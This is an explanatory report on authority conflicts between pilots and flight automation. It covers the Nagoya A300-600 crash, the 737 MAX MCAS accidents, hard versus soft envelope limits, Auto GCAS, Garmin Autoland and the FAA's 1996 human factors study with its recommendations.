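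Airbus's manual also gave pilots mixed guidance. It described the override as a protection against a misbehaving autopilot, but cautioned that using it in go-around or landing mode could be hazardous. It did not explain how to decide which applied. Pilots could also legitimately push on the column to help the autopilot while the airplane was capturing the descent path to the runway. The commission thought the Nagoya crew might have assumed that this worked throughout the approach, or that the captain might have been relying on his experience in the Boeing 747.

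The crash led the FAA to begin the study published as *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996).

### MCAS on the 737 MAX

At Nagoya the pilots could at least see an autopilot mode on their displays. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the autopilot was off and the pilots were fighting the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that worked only in manual flight. MCAS tilted the stabilizer nose-down when the angle of attack appeared too high with the flaps retracted. In both accidents, a false reading from a single sensor triggered it.

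Each MCAS activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees in a little under ten seconds. If a pilot pressed the trim switch on the control wheel, MCAS stopped and the stabilizer moved back for as long as the pilot held the switch. About five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS could start again if the sensor still showed a high angle. MCAS could repeat this without limit, so a pilot had to undo every activation completely to stay in trim. A pilot who reversed only 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement would be 5 degrees out of trim after ten activations.

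Pulling the column back did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, moving the column against the automatic trim interrupts the trim. Boeing designed MCAS to bypass that interruption because it was intended for maneuvers in which the pilot would already be pulling. The pilot could still raise the elevator, but the elevator and stabilizer then worked against each other, as at Nagoya, with the directions reversed.

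On Lion Air flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the captain countered the nose-down trim more than 20 times. According to Fortune (2018), the airplane gained and lost moderate amounts of altitude but remained in stable flight until the last half minute, when the pilots seem to have countered the trim less forcefully. AirInsight, an aviation trade publication, reports that the final dive began within seconds of the first officer taking control. All 189 people on board died. The force needed on the column also grew during the dive. Fortune notes that the 737 has a separate device that makes the column harder to pull when the instruments indicate a stall, so the false reading that triggered the nose-down trim may also have made it harder for the pilots to counter.

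The reliable way to stop MCAS was to cut electrical power to the trim motor with two cutout switches on the center pedestal and then turn the trim wheel by hand. A different crew had done this on the same airplane the day before. But its captain did not tell the maintenance staff about the switches or how the stabilizer had pushed the nose down, the Anchorage Daily News reported in *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). The airplane flew again the next morning with the same fault.

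Pilots had been told of MCAS by the time Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 and crashed, killing everyone on board. The crew used the cutout switches, but the airplane was flying so fast that they could not move the trim wheel by hand. They restored the electrical power and trimmed briefly, and MCAS activated again. According to *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, the engines had remained at takeoff thrust, and opposing MCAS with the column or the electric trim became increasingly difficult and finally impossible.

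The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020 with revised software. MCAS now compares two angle-of-attack sensors and turns itself off for the rest of the flight if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle of attack rises past the threshold, and it cannot move the stabilizer further than a pilot can counter by pulling the column. The last two changes would matter even if the sensors were perfect, because they let the pilot overcome MCAS with the column alone.

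Airbus and Boeing returned authority to the pilot in different ways. Airbus made the autopilot disconnect when the pilot applies force to the column, while Boeing kept MCAS running but limited it so that the pilot could overpower it. The Airbus method ends the conflict, but the pilot then has to notice that the autopilot is off and correct any trim it left behind. With Boeing's method, the pilot may still have to hold a limited force against the software.

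### Four kinds of authority conflict

The cases fall into four types, and some belong to more than one.

| Type | What happens | Cases | How the pilot gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override without disconnection | The pilot displaces one command, but the automation stays on and works through another control | A300-600 in 1985, Helsinki, Moscow, Nagoya | Disconnect, then trim |
| Silent disconnection | The automation switches off and the pilot thinks it is still on | Helsinki, Moscow | Fly by hand and trim |
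| Repeated re-engagement | The automation stops when the pilot intervenes and later starts again | Both 737 MAX accidents | Remove its power before speed builds up |
| Automation the pilot did not know was acting | The pilot has the wrong explanation for what the airplane is doing | A300-600 in 1985, Lion Air, Orly | Find out what is moving the controls, or disconnect everything |

Pilots can miss an autopilot disconnection even when warnings accompany it. The A300-600's manual describes a red warning light and a loud alarm when the autopilot disconnects, but the crews at Helsinki and Moscow, in closely related airplanes, still believed that their autopilots were engaged. This exposes a weakness in the Airbus remedy of letting force on the column disconnect the autopilot, because a pilot can then disconnect it without meaning to. Airbus's 1993 notice listed fewer unwanted disconnections among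 the benefits of the new software.

The Orly case occurred five months after Nagoya. An A310 approaching Paris exceeded the speed limit for its flaps by 2 knots, and the autoflight system changed to a mode that advanced the thrust levers. The crew did not recognize the change. They pulled the levers back, but then one pilot trimmed the stabilizer to 12.7 degrees nose-up while pushing the elevator nose-down, and thrust rose again. The nose reached 59 degrees and the airplane stalled, then recovered at 830 feet. French investigators attributed the incident to the pilot's trim and not to an autopilot override. A pilot can therefore set the stabilizer and elevator against each other without the autopilot, although here an unnoticed mode change started the sequence.

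### Pilot error, design error or failed coordination?

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve causes for the Nagoya accident. About five concern the crew's actions, and about five concern the equipment, the missing modification or its regulation. The other two combine both kinds, as when the accidental use of the go lever is listed together with the lever's design. France and Taiwan each objected to parts of this analysis in comments printed with the report. Both had an interest in the findings, since the airplane's maker was based in France and the airline in Taiwan.

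The French investigation bureau, the BEA, emphasized basic flying technique. Pilots learn early to disconnect an autopilot that does something unexpected, and to trim whenever they feel a steady force on the column. The BEA argued that the unusually heavy column was a clear sign of the problem and that both pilots had time to act on it. It added that the first officer had practiced overriding the autopilot in go-around mode in a simulator in 1992, and that earlier crews had recovered with ordinary techniques.

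It is hard to dispute that sustained nose-down trim after the autopilots disconnected would have dealt with the actual problem. But the first officer did disconnect them, and he had only eight seconds before the stall protection added full thrust. The earlier recoveries are weaker evidence than they look, because the Nagoya airplane was lower. In its first stall at Moscow, the A310 fell about 2,800 feet, from 4,327 to 1,487, while the Nagoya airplane never got above 1,730. The commission could not establish how the first officer had been taught the exercise. The captain had trained on a different simulator, which, according to French and Taiwanese participants, did not reproduce the override in go-around mode.

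Taiwan's representative, Lee Wan-Lee, emphasized the design. The rise in thrust had already made the column heavy, which would have masked the first movements of the stabilizer. The captain could not feel the column until he took over, and the cockpit was too dark for him to see the trim wheels. This explains well why neither pilot found the problem, but an audible warning might not have solved it. At Orly the warning for stabilizer movement sounded for ten seconds, and the crew still let the airplane get badly out of trim.

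Lee also proposed that a factor should count as a cause only if the accident would not have happened without it. This does not settle the dispute, because both the missing software and the first officer's continued pushing meet that test.

The two Lion Air flights come closer to an experiment, because the same airplane had the same fault on consecutive days and only one crew stopped MCAS. A crew could therefore handle the fault, but Boeing had needed nearly every crew to do so. *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found Boeing had wrongly assumed crews would respond correctly to an MCAS malfunction within three seconds, although crews did not know that MCAS existed. Given that assumption, "pilot error" explains little about why the second crew failed. The investigators did not blame the design alone,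 however, and listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*).

In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), a report to NASA, David Woods of Ohio State University and Nadine Sarter of the University of Illinois treated such accidents as breakdowns in coordination between crew and machine, rather than as the result of either human error or too much automation. They found that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew has gaps in its understanding of how the automation works, and feedback about its present and future behavior is weak. Crews then tend to discover from the airplane's behavior, instead of the displays, that the automation isn't doing what they expected, which may leave too little time to recover.

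Nagoya fits the coordination diagnosis closely. The stabilizer moved without a direct command, the crew did not know how to leave go-around mode, and the first clear sign of trouble was that the airplane would not descend. The diagnosis seems to fit Lion Air less well, because the crew could hardly coordinate with software that nobody had told them about. The more direct explanation is that Boeing gave MCAS too much authority and pilots too little information. The coordination diagnosis can also fit almost any accident involving a crew and a computer, so it needs to imply something more specific about prevention.

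Woods and Sarter concluded that small fixes to individual links in the chain miss the larger problem. The evidence from Nagoya is mixed. One small fix, the 1993 software, would probably have prevented the accident. But the 1988 software, also a small fix, covered the altitude-hold mode involved in the 1985 incident and left out go-around mode, which was the mode involved at Helsinki, Moscow and Nagoya.

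## Should the pilot always have the last word?

After Nagoya and the 737 MAX accidents, Airbus and Boeing changed their software so that the pilot could override the automation. Other designs deliberately prevent this. The computers of an Airbus fly-by-wire airliner block certain inputs, and a system on American F-16 fighters takes control away from the pilot altogether. These designs are the hardest cases for Billings's rule that the pilot must be in command.

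### Hard and soft limits

A hard limit keeps the airplane within a set angle, speed or load, however far the pilot moves the stick. A soft limit warns the pilot and makes the controls heavier, but a pilot who keeps pushing or pulling can go past it.

On an A320, the sidestick pushes back with the same spring force in a gentle turn as at the limit. If the pilot rolls to 25 degrees of bank and centers the stick, the airplane stays there. Past 33 degrees, it rolls back to 33 when the pilot lets go, and at 67 degrees it stops rolling even with the stick hard over. Pulling back commands a load factor, the ratio of lift to weight, which the software limits to 2.5 g with the flaps up. Close to a stall, stick position sets the angle of attack instead. Holding the stick fully back gives the largest angle the software permits, which is slightly below the stall angle.

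The pilot cannot override these limits by applying more force to the stick. They disappear only when the computers switch to a simpler set of control laws, either because of failures or because the crew has turned off units that supply air data.

Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, beginning with the 777, resist steep banks and stalls but let the pilot override that resistance, an approach the magazine Airways sums up as "command, don't constrain". Computers make the control column and wheel feel like those of a cable-driven airplane. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, the wheel pushes back toward level, but the pilot can hold it over. As the airplane slows toward a stall, the trim stops helping, so the pilot has to pull harder and harder, and then the column shakes. A pilot who keeps pulling can still stall the airplane.

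### The makers' arguments

Airbus (2023) describes loss of control in flight as a leading cause of accidents since aviation began. It presents envelope protection as a way to give pilots the airplane's best performance without the risk of stalling or overstressing it. The company counts the protections as a third barrier, for the rare cases when a crew has lost track of the situation or has to maneuver very quickly.

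Fear of the limit can also make pilots too gentle. In an account of Airbus's reasoning, Aviation Today (1999) noted that an airline pilot may rarely exceed 1.25 g in a whole career and is unlikely to pull exactly 2.5 g when a mountain appears ahead. In an Airbus, the pilot can pull the stick all the way back. The airplane then pitches up to the best angle of attack, retracts the speed brakes and applies takeoff thrust.

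Boeing argues that the pilot is the final authority and that no designer can foresee every emergency. Billings was closer to this view, since he wanted pilots to be able to exceed normal limits when they had to. The usual example is the China Airlines 747 that fell into a spiral dive in 1985. Its crew pulled about 5 g, twice the design limit, and landed the airplane with a damaged tail. A hard limit of 2.5 g would have slowed the recovery and used more altitude. Airbus can answer that its bank limit would have resisted the roll that began the dive. Both points are reasonable, and the choice depends on whether pilots more often exceed a limit by mistake or because they need to.

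Accident statistics do not show whether the pilot should always have the last word, because Airbus's figures for fourth-generation jets group the Boeing 777 and 787 with its own airplanes. A safety plan that SKYbrary's *SE040* records as completed also allowed either approach. It called for makers of new airplanes to provide protection against low speed and steep bank "using hard or soft limits".

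### Escaping from terrain

The best argument for hard limits is escape from terrain. Aviation Today reports that Airbus pilots who pull the stick fully back lose less altitude than they would by controlling the airplane manually, and that in most collisions with terrain, 100 feet is the difference between survival and death. An airplane descending at 2,000 feet a minute loses 100 feet in three seconds, about as long as a startled pilot might take to find the right pitch.

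But this claim comes from the maker of one of the designs, and the comparison combines several functions. Part of the gain comes from retracting the speed brakes and adding thrust, which a soft-limit airplane could also do automatically. This part matters, as in 1995, when the crew of an American Airlines 757 near Cali, Colombia, pulled up with the speed brakes still out and hit a mountain. Only the rest of the gain, from being able to pull up without caution, is due to the hard limit itself. To measure it, researchers would have to give the same crews the same surprise in simulators that differed only in the type of limit.

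### The Hudson River ditching

On 15 January 2009, a US Airways A320 flew into a flock of geese after leaving New York, lost thrust in both engines and landed on the Hudson River. Everyone survived. The captain had let the speed fall on the way down, so the airplane was already in its angle-of-attack protection mode when he pulled back to flare (raise the nose and slow the descent just before touchdown).

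The protection let him hold the stick back without any danger of a stall, which would have been disastrous at that height, but it also gave him less pitch than he asked for. *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the FAA's summary of the accident, says that the protection "inhibited the flare". The airplane touched down at about 125 knots, after its angle of attack had risen from roughly 8 to 13 degrees.

*Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a thread on a pilots' forum, quotes the investigation on the cause. In protection mode, the software includes a damping term meant to suppress a phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an airplane trades height for speed and back again. Below 100 feet, this term weakened the response to the captain's larger and larger pulls. The airplane hit the water descending at 750 feet a minute. Its angle of attack was still below the maximum the software allows, so the captain did not get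 all the lift that should have been available within the hard limit.

In *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) treated this as a gap in training. It found that pilots would better understand the airplane's response if they knew that the protection could weaken their stick inputs, and it recommended that the FAA require Airbus operators to teach this. Leaving the software unchanged is defensible, because without the protection the pilot would have had to judge the margin above the stall himself, over water, after losing thrust in both engines. But crews still need to know about the protection to allow for it.

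### A limit that acted on false data

In October 2008, the flight control computers of a Qantas A330 pushed its nose down even though, unlike the Hudson airplane, it was not close to its limit. It was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units sent out brief, false spikes showing a very high angle of attack. The computers had a filter for such spikes, but it failed when the spikes were about 1.2 seconds apart, so the computers responded as if the airplane were about to stall.

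In 2008, the flight control computers on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, wrongly commanded the nose down because their filter let through false angle-of-attack data. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw unbelted people against the ceiling and injured more than 100 passengers and crew. A few minutes later the computers commanded the nose down again, less severely. Airbus then changed the filter.

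Billings had this sort of case in mind when he wrote that control automation should not be able to make a bad situation worse, although here the situation had been good. On a soft-limit airplane, the same false data could have made the column shake and become heavier, but the pilot could have held the nose where it was. The 737 MAX accidents are a reason not to find this very reassuring, since MCAS was not a hard limit and the crews had a way to stop it.

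### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does more than impose a limit, because it flies the airplane. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn or lose their sense of which way is up. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA. Earlier systems only sounded a warning, which can't help an unconscious pilot.

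Skoog (2009), NASA's project manager, describes how automatic ground collision avoidance works in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*. The aircraft carries a digital map of terrain heights. The system scans the part of the map that the aircraft could reach and reduces it to a profile of the highest point at each distance. It also continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, with a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb. The system takes control only when that path has almost no clearance left above the profile. It then flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot.

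Its designers ranked three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the mission, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions ranks last even though it is the system's purpose. The system may maneuver only when it is reasonably certain that doing so will not make matters worse, so it checks its own data first. To reduce the chance of a wrong maneuver, the designers accepted that the system would sometimes fail to act.

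Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the second rule took extensive tuning. Test pilots flew at terrain under varied conditions and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The results gave the latest moment at which a pilot would choose to recover. The nuisance budget, as the engineers call it, is the time between that moment and the last one at which a maximum-performance recovery would still clear the ground. If the system takes over within this period, it does not interrupt a conscious pilot, who would already have pulled up.

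The budget is in seconds because distance is a poor measure of danger. A fighter 500 feet above flat ground is safe in level flight but about three-quarters of a second from impact in a 60-degree dive at 450 knots. Test crews began with a margin of at least four seconds and reduced it to three, two and then one and a half, stopping sooner if they reached their comfort threshold. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in that program, along with low-level flights to check for unwarranted ones.

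The pilot keeps several kinds of control. Two chevrons on the head-up display move toward each other as the system gets closer to acting. The pilot can switch the system off, interrupt a recovery with a paddle switch on the stick, or, when disoriented but conscious, start a recovery manually. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) includes letting the pilot intervene in its meaning of "do no harm", along with not injuring the pilot and not losing control of the aircraft. In one example of a handover, a student pilot in Arizona passed out in a hard turn, the system began to roll the F-16 upright, and the student regained consciousness and added to the pull-up.

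Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in 2014, by the latest count. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary gave this figure when she announced that Israel would fit the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The count excludes the June 2020 rescue of an F-22 and its pilot, which Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes. The count comes from the manufacturer, and each save rests on a judgment about what would otherwise have happened, though that judgment is not difficult when the pilot is unconscious in a dive. An expert at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) considers ground collisions "essentially solved" on the F-16 models that first received the system.

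Airliners could not simply copy the fighter system, which can wait so long to act because a fighter can pull 5 g. In a pull-up at constant speed, the height lost is roughly proportional to 1/(n − 1), where n is the load factor. An airliner pulling 2.5 g therefore needs about 2.7 times as much height (4 ÷ 1.5) as a fighter pulling 5 g at the same speed and dive angle. Its system would have to start the recovery earlier, when a competent crew might still intend to do something else. That would leave less margin, and possibly none, for avoiding unnecessary interventions.

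### Emergency autoland

Garmin's Autoland, which regulators first approved in 2020, applies the same idea to a whole landing in small aircraft. It is meant for when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it by pressing a guarded button, and it can start by itself when the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. It chooses an airport based on runway length, distance, weather, terrain and fuel. It announces its plan by radio in a synthetic voice, flies the approach, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts off the engines. Pressing the autopilot disconnect button cancels it.

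Garmin's Autoland system was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when it landed a twin-engine King Air B200 at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Garmin confirmed the activation and the safe landing. The pilot was first reported to be incapacitated, because the system's synthetic voice had announced this on the radio. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, corrected this, saying that both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks after the cabin lost pressure. The system had engaged automatically when the cabin altitude passed its limit, and the pilots decided to let it continue.

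The pilots were still exercising command during the system's first emergency landing, since both were capable and could have cancelled it but chose not to. The landing also supports Billings's point that a computer cannot distinguish a decision to do nothing from a failure to act. The system's error about the pilots' condition was harmless this time and even helped by clearing traffic out of the way. With a less cautious design, the same error could have much more serious consequences.

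### Automation that watches the pilot

In the usual cockpit arrangement, the pilot monitors an autopilot. With Auto GCAS, the pilot flies while the automation monitors the pilot and intervenes only when needed. This answers much of Bainbridge's argument, because the pilot stays in practice and the machine does the monitoring.

The weakness is that crews come to rely on the automation that monitors them. Billings described how devices that airlines had installed as backups became the primary alert after a period of dependable service. Examples were altitude alerts and takeoff configuration warnings, which sound when the wing flaps are not set. A Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and a Delta 727 at Dallas both crashed after their crews apparently missed the settings check and the takeoff warning also failed.

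Auto GCAS could invite something similar. After interviewing 15 test pilots, Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively and use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they can get. The system's designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they did before. However, *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found that operational F-16 pilots generally trusted the system appropriately and kept a healthy skepticism. These were first-year interviews, though, and reliance on the older warnings grew over years of good service.

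### When machine authority works

Auto GCAS succeeded with a brief takeover, a single narrow goal, a clear trigger and a way for the pilot to regain control. Other cases show that some of these conditions matter more than others.

| Case | Time in control | Trigger | Pilot's way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Seconds | Predicted collision, after checks on the data | Switch on the stick |
| Emergency autoland | Until the airplane stops | Button, or signs that the pilot cannot fly | Disconnect button |
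| A320 on the Hudson | Last seconds of flight | A high angle of attack, correctly measured | None in the time left |
| A330 in 2008 | Under two seconds | False data from one unit | None until the command ended |
| Original MCAS | Up to ten seconds, repeated | False data from one sensor | Trim, then cutout switches |

The successes differ from the failures more in what triggered the automation than in how long it acted or how narrow its goal was. The A330's computers acted wrongly even though they intervened for less than two seconds and only to prevent a stall, whereas Autoland succeeded while controlling the King Air all the way to the runway. Auto GCAS checks its data before it acts and does not intervene if the data are doubtful, while the A330 and the 737 MAX acted on one bad source. The crew must also know what is happening and be able to retake control in the time available, which was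 often not the case with the cutout switches on the 737 MAX.

Auto GCAS and Autoland fit Billings's principles better than they first appear to, because a pilot can cancel either one, which makes them subordinate automation in his sense. When the pilot is unconscious, they don't take command away from him, because he is already unable to exercise it.

The hard limit is different because it prevents a conscious pilot from exceeding it, even if the pilot has a good reason. Billings's argument from responsibility counts against it, but that argument does not show that pilots with soft limits have fewer accidents. Airbus could meet part of the objection and keep the protection by adding a deliberate override that a pilot can reach in a second or two. A frightened pilot might use the override at the wrong moment, and only trials with surprised crews could show how often that would happen.

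## What did the FAA's human factors team find in 1996?

In March 1995, ten months after the Nagoya crash, the FAA chartered a team to find out whether crews' difficulties with automation were specific to particular airplanes or common to the whole current fleet. In June 1996, the team reported that it had found these difficulties to some degree in every type it studied, regardless of who built or flew it. The team considered these shared weaknesses a greater threat than the faults of any one design, and harder to fix.

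### The team and its evidence

Two FAA engineers and Kathy Abbott of NASA led the team. Its other FAA members included test pilots and specialists in airline operations. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), through which European regulators cooperated before EASA, sent test pilots from France, Britain and the Netherlands and a French specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. David Woods, Nadine Sarter and Robert Helmreich, who studied crew teamwork at the University of Texas, advised the team. The charter limited the team to the systems that manage the flight path on 15 airliner models from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker.

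The team read accident and incident reports, research papers and the confidential reports that pilots send to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It also met with manufacturers, airlines and pilots' unions, but ran no experiments of its own. It asked airlines whether the automation had surprised their crews, and asked manufacturers how they decided which tasks to automate.

This evidence shows what kinds of failure occur but not how often. The team's appendix lists 24 accidents and incidents, half of them fatal. In the magazine Flight International, Learmount counted 13 involving Airbus airplanes, six involving Boeings and three involving McDonnell Douglas airplanes. Those counts are not a basis for comparing the manufacturers' safety, because the team chose the cases as examples and did not relate them to the number of flights. The confidential reports have a similar limit, since they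 come only from pilots who choose to submit them.

### Management of automation

Pilots, some with thousands of hours on the airplane they were discussing, told the team that they often asked what the automation was doing, why it had done that and what it would do next. Many had trouble with the difference between modes that control speed by raising or lowering the nose and modes that control it with thrust, though they used both methods when flying by hand. The FMS modes for climbing and descending were the hardest to understand, yet some airlines taught them briefly or not at all and expected pilots to learn them on passenger flights. According to Learmount, Abbott said most pilots reported learning the automation on the job and taking about a year to become competent.

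The team was also worried about when crews chose to use automation. Some crews turned to it when they were in trouble, although designers and regulators had assumed they would switch it off or at least fall back on a simpler mode. In March 1995 a Tarom A310 took off from Bucharest in heavy snow. When the crew selected climb thrust, the right thrust lever jammed at takeoff thrust while the left one slowly moved back to idle. The imbalance rolled the airplane left to about 170 degrees of bank, almost upside down, and it hit the ground. During the attempted recovery, the crew tried to engage the autopilot and made only small rudder and elevator movements until the last seconds. In a less serious case, a crew followed the flight director while the speed fell too low, and then engaged the autopilot to recover.

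The team suggested several reasons, including the automation's reliability, protections that pilots believed it had, and pilots' declining confidence in their own flying, but could not separate them. The team did not tell pilots to always switch the automation off, because some emergencies, such as an engine failure in cruise, are easier to handle with it on.

Turning to the autopilot was riskier than many crews realized, because some autopilots would fly the airplane below its stall warning speed or above its maximum speed. An autopilot set to hold a rate of climb can keep raising the nose as the speed drops. One pilot reported that this had "nearly resulted in a stall" while he was reading his charts.

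Two cases in June 1994 involved the mode that levels an airplane off at a selected altitude. Near Manchester, a Britannia 757 entered it shortly after takeoff. The autothrottle reduced power while the flight director commanded the nose up, and the speed fell toward the minimum for a safe climb with one engine out before the crew lowered the nose. Nine days later, an A330 on a test flight at Toulouse unexpectedly switched to the equivalent mode during a simulated engine failure. The mode had no limit on pitch, so the nose rose too far, the airplane lost speed and the crew lost control, with fatal results.

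Combining manual and automatic control could also cause trouble. In 1993 an Air France 747-400 approached Tahiti with the autopilot off and the autothrottle on. At the point where a crew that can't see the runway must climb away, the FMS commanded a go-around and the autothrottle added power. The crew pulled the thrust levers back and held them there, but two seconds before touchdown one lever advanced to nearly full thrust. The airplane ran off the side of the runway. The team accepted combining the two kinds of control where the manufacturer had designed for it and the airline had trained its crews to do it.

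Boeing's 1993 study of accidents suggested a simpler remedy. It found that better adherence to procedures by the pilot flying could have prevented more of the accidents than any other measure. The team replied that the study did not examine why crews deviated from procedures, or count the accidents that crews had prevented by deviating.

### Situation awareness

The team used "situation awareness" to mean a crew's knowledge of what the airplane and its systems are doing and what they will do next. Nearly everyone the team met shared its concern about modes. A mode appears as a short abbreviation on a display that also shows attitude, speed and altitude, so a pilot who is looking elsewhere can miss a change. On some Boeings, the system stops following a computed descent path if the speed strays too far from its target. The display then changes from "VNAV PTH" to "VNAV SPD", and the airplane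 will probably miss its next altitude restriction. On some other airplanes, the button for a mode lit up when a pilot pressed it, even if the mode had not engaged.

Nearly everyone also agreed that there were too many modes. None of the airlines that commented used all of them, but each mode existed because at least one airline wanted it. Somebody suggested simplifying the display by leaving out brief transitional modes, such as the one that captures an altitude. The team rejected this because crews need to know about any state that changes how the airplane will respond. The events at Manchester and Toulouse support that decision, since both involved this kind of mode.

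Crews could also lose track of where they were. In December 1995 the crew of the American Airlines 757 near Cali accepted a more direct approach at short notice. By the time they entered the Tulua beacon into the FMS, they had already passed it, and the autopilot began to turn back. The crew intervened, but the changes of course had put them on a path toward a mountain. Learmount adds that, according to evidence that emerged after the team had reported, the FMS database named beacons differently from the paper charts, so an entry meant for a beacon on the approach sent the airplane toward another one, 120 degrees off its heading.

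The autopilot can hide a problem as well. In 1991 a faulty autopilot rolled an Evergreen 747 so slowly that the pilots could not feel it, and they had no view outside that would have shown it. When failure lights for the navigation system came on and they found out, the airplane had already banked past 90 degrees.

### Causes in the aviation system

The team traced these weaknesses to the organizations that design, approve and operate airliners, which shared information poorly. Airlines complained that when they reported a problem, manufacturers would tell them no other airline had it. Manufacturers complained that airlines sent them too little data. On the MD-80, for example, a pilot who needs full rudder after an engine failure may have to release the pedal, center it and press again. This contributed to an incident at one American airline, which then changed its manuals, but the team did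 not know how many other airlines had done the same. Large American airlines had planned to start exchanging safety data in January 1996, but legal concerns stopped them.

Designers and regulators also considered human performance too late. Manufacturers usually decided what a system would do before bringing in human factors specialists. Regulators evaluated the cockpit as a whole mainly during flight tests, when changes were expensive, so they sometimes accepted a new pilot procedure instead of a design change. If an airline later dropped the procedure, the original hazard could return.

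Even an evaluator who found a problem might have no rule to support a demand for change. During the A320's certification, someone pointed out that the displays for descent rate and descent angle were similar. Those involved thought that other displays would compensate and that crews would monitor the descent. The Strasbourg crash suggests they were wrong. Part 25 dealt with human performance mainly in terms of workload. Many other rules required only that a maneuver not demand "exceptional piloting skill", which is little help in judging whether a mode display is clear. A rule could even create a hazard. According to Learmount, European regulators had required that force on the A300-600's column not disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode, to protect go-arounds begun during blind landings. They dropped the requirement in March 1996.

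The team found knowledge gaps in every group it examined. None of the four airframe makers it visited gave its designers a comprehensive written set of human-centered principles, though two published one soon afterwards. FAA test pilots had few objective criteria, so they judged cockpits largely by their own experience. Makers said the results varied depending on who made the decision.

The cultural evidence came mostly from a survey of pilots that was still in progress. The share of pilots who agreed that their airline expected them always to use automation ranged from 32% to 84% across national cultures. A designer who pictures only one kind of pilot could therefore be badly wrong about the others. However, the survey measured attitudes, not what pilots did in the cockpit, and the team called its own work on culture very limited.

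### The 51 recommendations

| Group | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring safety and rewarding improvements | 3 | Use incidents and common errors as measures of safety |
| Management of automation | 5 | Tell crews when the autopilot will change mode by itself |
| Situation awareness | 9 | Standardize the location and movement of go-around switches |
| Communication and coordination | 10 | Share safety data across the industry |
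| Processes for design, regulation and training | 3 | Write guiding principles for designers |
| Criteria and standards | 4 | Update the autopilot rule |
| Knowledge and skills | 13 | Put human factors specialists on certification teams |
| Culture and language | 4 | Simplify cockpit messages for crews whose first language is not English |

The FAA team's broadest recommendation for designers was that an industry group should write guiding principles for human-centered flight decks. As part of these principles, the team suggested that designers identify the pilots' tasks, including the mental ones, and the information each task requires. Designers should also allow for the full range of ways pilots might behave, and test how pilots perform in realistic scenarios as well as asking for their opinions. Much of this resembles Billings's principles, but it describes steps that an outsider could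 check.

The team also wanted the FAA to require a review of human performance from early in the design until certification. The review would also cover later modifications by other companies, which might not know the assumptions behind the original cockpit.

The team's most ambitious proposal was to make evaluation for design-induced error part of type certification. Evaluators would look for features that lead crews into predictable mistakes, and for the consequences of those mistakes. The team thought this might have caught both the A320's descent display and the A300-600's tendency to go out of trim. That is easier to believe in hindsight, and the team admitted that existing methods might not be good enough. In the A320's case, somebody had found the problem, but evaluators had no standard for deciding that it was serious enough to fix.

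Two recommendations concerned the autopilot rule, section 25.1329. At the time, the rule prohibited hazardous deviations from the flight path, but it assumed that a pilot would begin to correct a malfunction within a reasonable time. The team asked for a full revision covering envelope protection, the number and complexity of modes, and how the cockpit displays them. It also wanted interim guidance on autopilots that could put the airplane badly out of trim or at a dangerous speed. Separately, it asked the FAA to review all airliner autopilots already in service for these problems.

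The team also recommended developing better feedback to show the crew when the autoflight system acts without an instruction, rejects a pilot's command, or is about to do something they would want to know about.

### Agreement on the goal but not the method

The team wrote that "it is relatively easy to get agreement that automation should be human-centered" but much harder to agree on how to achieve it. It found this kind of disagreement in its interviews. In Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, the thrust levers stay still while the autothrust changes engine power, whereas in other airliners they move and pilots can feel them. Airbus suggested that moving levers can mislead pilots, because their position shows only the thrust commanded, and it provided extra visual cues instead. The team could not say which design was better, because nobody had established how much feedback pilots need or in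 what form. Airlines also disagreed about whether crews should call out every mode change. Some thought the callouts kept both pilots informed, while others thought they were distracting.

Everyone in these disputes could claim to be human-centered. The team quoted Billings's definition of the term, but it could not settle the disputes. Settling them would have required measuring how crews perform with each design, which the team had neither the time nor the mandate to do.

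### Paying for safety without an accident

The team often heard that a feature must be safe because it had never caused an accident. The team objected that most accidents have many precursors, and that the cost of a change is easy to calculate but the accidents it prevents are not.

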